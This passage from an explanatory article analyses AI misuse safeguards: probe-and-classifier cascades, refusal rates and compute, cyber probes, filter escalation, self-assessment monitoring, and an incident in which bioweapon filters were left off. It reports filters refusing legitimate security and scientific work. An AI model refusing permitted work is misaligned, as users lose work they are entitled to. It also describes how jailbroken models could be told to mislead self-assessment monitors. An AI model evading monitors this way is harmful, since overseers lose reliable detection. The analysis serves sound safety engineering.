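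A shadow deployment also can't show how users react to refusals. In live use, someone whose harmless question is refused may rephrase it and trigger the system again, while an attacker may keep searching for a wording that gets through. And the test covered a single month that included the Christmas holidays, when people may use Claude differently.

### Refusals and compute for four systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the production system with the three earlier systems their testers attacked. They express compute relative to the last-generation system, which they set to 100.

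| System | Relative compute | Share of production queries refused | Refusals per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production system: cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

The production system uses about 29 times less compute than the last-generation system. The 40-fold reduction mentioned earlier is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four.

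Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the rate Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a different model with different traffic. (The 0.038% in the table is a separate figure, for the exchange classifier.) The production system refuses 32% fewer queries than the last-generation system in the table, but 39% more (140 more per million) than the cascade without a probe.

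Adding the probe saved a lot of compute but did not reduce refusals. One possible reason is that the probe more often flags harmless scientific requests, as it did in the offline tests. Another is that the cascade without a probe guarded Claude Opus 4, whose users may ask different questions from Sonnet 4.5 users. The table doesn't show how much either explanation contributes, and nobody outside Anthropic can calculate error bars without the number of queries behind each rate.

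The first two rows also show how poorly a public dataset can predict live refusal rates. The researchers set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, one system refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, a difference of almost a factor of two. A shadow deployment lets an operator correct the threshold before it affects anyone.

### Where the figure of about 1% comes from

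The 3.5 in the table is a share of the older classifiers' compute, not Claude's. Anthropic estimates in its summary that the production system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

The two figures are roughly consistent. Sharma and colleagues estimated from prices that the first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the last-generation system in the table adds the same percentage, the production system adds 0.035 × 23.7%, or 0.83%. The close match is partly luck, because the last-generation system in the table has a smaller output classifier and guarded a different model.

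The overhead also depends on which model the system guards. By the cascade formula given earlier, the added share is approximately

f × r,

where f is the escalation rate and r is the compute of the second-stage classifier divided by that of the guarded model. With f at 5.5%, an overhead of 1% implies that r is about 18%. On a guarded model that needs half as much compute, r would be 36% and the overhead 2%. If Sonnet 4.5 needs less compute than Opus 4.0, the overhead during the shadow deployment was therefore probably above 1%. Even 2% would be far below the 23.7% of the first system.

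### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse, and that these probes run in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This is evidence that a second large developer found probes practical to run.

The paper is weaker evidence about what the deployed probes do. It tests probes only on prompts and names probes on the model's outputs as future work. The word "informed" also allows for the deployed designs to differ from the tested ones. When a prompt scores above the threshold, the paper says only that the system can start a countermeasure instead of continuing to generate. The countermeasure could be a refusal, a check by a larger model or something else.

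Google's published error rates come from stored test sets. The ordinary prompts included real user traffic with personal information removed, prompts from capability tests, and synthetic prompts. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of the short ordinary prompts. That is 14 times Anthropic's refusal rate, which describes a whole cascade rather than a single probe. A fairer comparison is with the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates, although the two probes look for different kinds of misuse in different traffic.

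### Six cyber probes for Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it announced six new cybersecurity probes to help "track different forms of potential misuse". The announcement describes them as methods of detecting harmful responses. Cyber Security News reports that they measure the model's activations while it generates a response, a stage that Google's experiments did not cover.

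At launch, Anthropic presented the probes as a way to track misuse rather than block it, but said it "may institute real-time intervention to block abuse" in the near future. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) also describes blocking as a possibility, and quotes Anthropic's warning that it would create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work. Fortune (2026), however, reports that Anthropic was already expanding its enforcement to include blocking.

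Blocking may have started within weeks. According to gentic.news' *Claude Code's New Cybersecurity Guardrails* (2026), users began reporting in late February that Opus 4.6 was refusing legitimate security work, such as analysing vulnerabilities and comparing software patches. The evidence is weak because the article was AI-generated from user posts, and it doesn't establish whether a probe caused the refusals. Anthropic did announce safeguards that automatically block high-risk cyber requests for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

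Running six probes instead of one takes little extra compute. On Gemma 3 27B, six linear probes that read every layer would need about 4 million operations per token, or 0.007% of what the model needs. False alarms are a bigger concern. If each probe flagged 0.1% of harmless exchanges and their errors were independent, together they would flag 0.6% of them. That might be acceptable for a system that only logs, but it is twelve times the refusal rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment. Using six probes does give the operator some information about the type of misuse and allows a different threshold for each type.

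Opus 4.6 can also write answers of up to 128,000 tokens, about 210 times the average of 607 in Anthropic's earlier traffic sample. False alarm rates measured on that traffic may therefore not hold for Opus 4.6.

### Claude Fable 5 and undisclosed classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter triggers, the system passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a report on the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it, Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

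This 5% is not comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the shadow deployment, because one session can contain many queries. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering a filter, a session of 20 queries would have about a 1% chance of at least one trigger. A 5% chance per session would require about 0.26% per query. Fable 5's filters also cover more subjects, and switching to another model is milder than a refusal, so Anthropic had reasons to set them more strictly.

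Users soon complained about false alarms. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology had set off the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer triggered a switch to the weaker model by asking "What is protein?", although the same question later got a normal answer. These cases show that the filters sometimes misfired badly, but they don't establish how often this happened.

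This system plausibly included a probe. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic's current filters, introduced earlier in 2026, catch harmful prompts more reliably and cost far less than the previous ones. Both improvements fit the cascade with a probe. But ilsoftware.it reports that Anthropic did not give full technical details, and neither account identifies which stage misfired on the question about protein.

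The word "classifier" can refer to a probe or to a separate model, so it doesn't show which one a deployed system uses. For example, OpenAI describes the first stage of its biology safeguard as a "fast, topical classifier model" (quoted by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), which leaves unclear whether the classifier reads text or activations.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Anthropic has since added a monitor that has the guarded model assess its own conversations. According to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the system appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused, and explains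 the assessment in one sentence.

The method resembles the suffix probe from Anthropic's 2025 study, except that the model writes its judgement out.

Business Today reports that self-assessment has run since June on a large part of Claude's traffic, and that it is available on every Claude model since Fable 5. Users don't see the assessments. The system flags conversations for later review but doesn't block anything, so Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards to stop harmful answers.

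On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false positive rate was 1%. The share flagged among the lower-priority conversations must therefore be below 78%. It would be about 74% if a fifth of the conversations flagged by the classifier were high-priority.

These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so misuse that both systems missed doesn't count against self-assessment. If that classifier's judgement also defines the false positives, some of them may be real misuse that only self-assessment detected. This is more plausible because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

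A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would catch 780 of them and flag about 9,990 others, so the stronger classifier would also flag about one in 14 of the conversations that self-assessment flagged. This rate is manageable for offline review, since reviewers can use the priority score to decide where to start.

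Self-assessment needs little compute because the model can reuse its stored results for the conversation (the KV cache). It has to process only the instruction and its own short assessment.

The comparison below applies the earlier rule of thumb to an exchange of average length in Anthropic's 2025 sample, with 19,930 tokens in the prompt and answer combined. It assumes that the guarded model is Gemma 3 27B, the instruction is 50 tokens long and the assessment is 60 tokens long.

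| Monitor | Tokens processed | Operations per token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers | 19,930 | 666,624 | 13 billion |
| Self-assessment | 110 | 54 billion | 5.9 trillion |
| Separate classifier, 4 billion parameters | 19,930 | 8 billion | 159 trillion |

On these assumptions, self-assessment needs about 27 times less compute than the separate classifier but about 450 times more than the probe. The compute for self-assessment hardly depends on the length of the conversation, so the 4-billion-parameter classifier would need less for conversations shorter than about 740 tokens. Attention to earlier tokens, which the rule of thumb leaves out, would add to the compute for both language models.

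O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model judging the conversation is the same one that has just answered. A small external classifier may understand less, but the jailbreak that worked on the main model may not have affected it. Self-assessment works only if the instruction to assess the conversation overcomes the influence of the attacker's prompt, which is still part of that conversation. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to bypass its safeguards.

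A probe shares part of this weakness, because the attacker's prompt also shapes the activations it reads, but a probe doesn't follow instructions. An attacker can tell the model to describe the conversation as harmless if anyone asks, and a model that has already accepted a harmful request might comply. The same sentence would fool a probe only if it changed the activations in a way that lowered the probe's score. O'Shei recommends using self-assessment alongside controls that the model can't override by what it says.

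The two methods also suit different tasks. A probe can stop an answer partway through, while self-assessment starts only after the answer is complete. Self-assessment names the kind of harm and gives a reason, which helps a reviewer more than a probe's single score does. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models improve.

### What a serving system has to provide

To run a probe, an operator has to change the serving system, the software that runs the model for users. This software normally only needs to return text, but with a probe it must also read the activations for every token and act on the resulting score.

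A server handles many conversations at once, so it has to keep a separate running average for each. At four bytes per number, an exponential moving average for 10,000 conversations takes about 40 kilobytes, and a 16-token window would take 640 kilobytes. Both are very small, so the main advantage of the moving average is simpler software.

Large models often run on several chips that each hold different layers, so a probe that reads every layer needs data from every chip. Because a linear probe's score is a sum, each chip can compute its own layers' share of the score and pass on a single number instead of thousands. An attention probe on one middle layer doesn't need to combine results across chips, but it needs more computation on the chip that holds that layer.

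When the probe escalates an answer partway through, the second-stage classifier first has to read the whole conversation up to that point, because it hasn't processed any of it before. In Anthropic's 2025 sample, the average prompt alone had more than 19,000 tokens. The operator can hold back the rest of the answer while the classifier catches up, which also delays users with harmless requests, or keep sending text and risk showing something harmful. After that, the classifier can check new tokens in batches and reuse its stored results for the earlier ones.

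The credits in *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggest how much work it takes to develop and deploy a probe. The paper lists three core contributors to the probe's development and 14 people who worked on the infrastructure for probes and classifiers, with two people in both groups.

Each model also needs its own probe. The offline tests in the paper used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the shadow deployment used one on Sonnet 4.5, so the 1.4% of stored attacks that got past the first probe doesn't measure how well the deployed one works. An operator that has several models and wants to detect several kinds of misuse soon needs many probes. Six cyber probes on each of three models would mean 18 to train, calibrate and test.

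When Fable 5's filters pass a request to Opus 4.8, a probe trained on Fable 5 can't score the answer because Opus 4.8 writes it. The operator needs a second probe for Opus 4.8 or an external classifier. Anthropic also offers its models through several cloud platforms, and a probe covers a platform's traffic only if the serving system there runs the probe.

### Traffic that the filters don't cover

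A refusal rate describes only the traffic that a safeguard checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case in which much of the traffic went unchecked. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the biological filters' blocking and logging for contractors' conversations with Claude. Without the logs, nobody could find flagged conversations later except by going back to the raw transcripts.

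Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic also concluded that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have gained access by getting a job at one of its vendors. The Next Web's account concerns the biological filters in general and doesn't show that a probe was at fault.

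The same fault would also completely disable a probe. A probe that isn't running flags nothing, so its chart of daily flags would look the same as if there were no misuse. An operator can detect this by comparing the number of exchanges the probe scores with the total number of exchanges. Regularly sending known harmful test prompts through every product and account type would also reveal a filter that someone has switched off.
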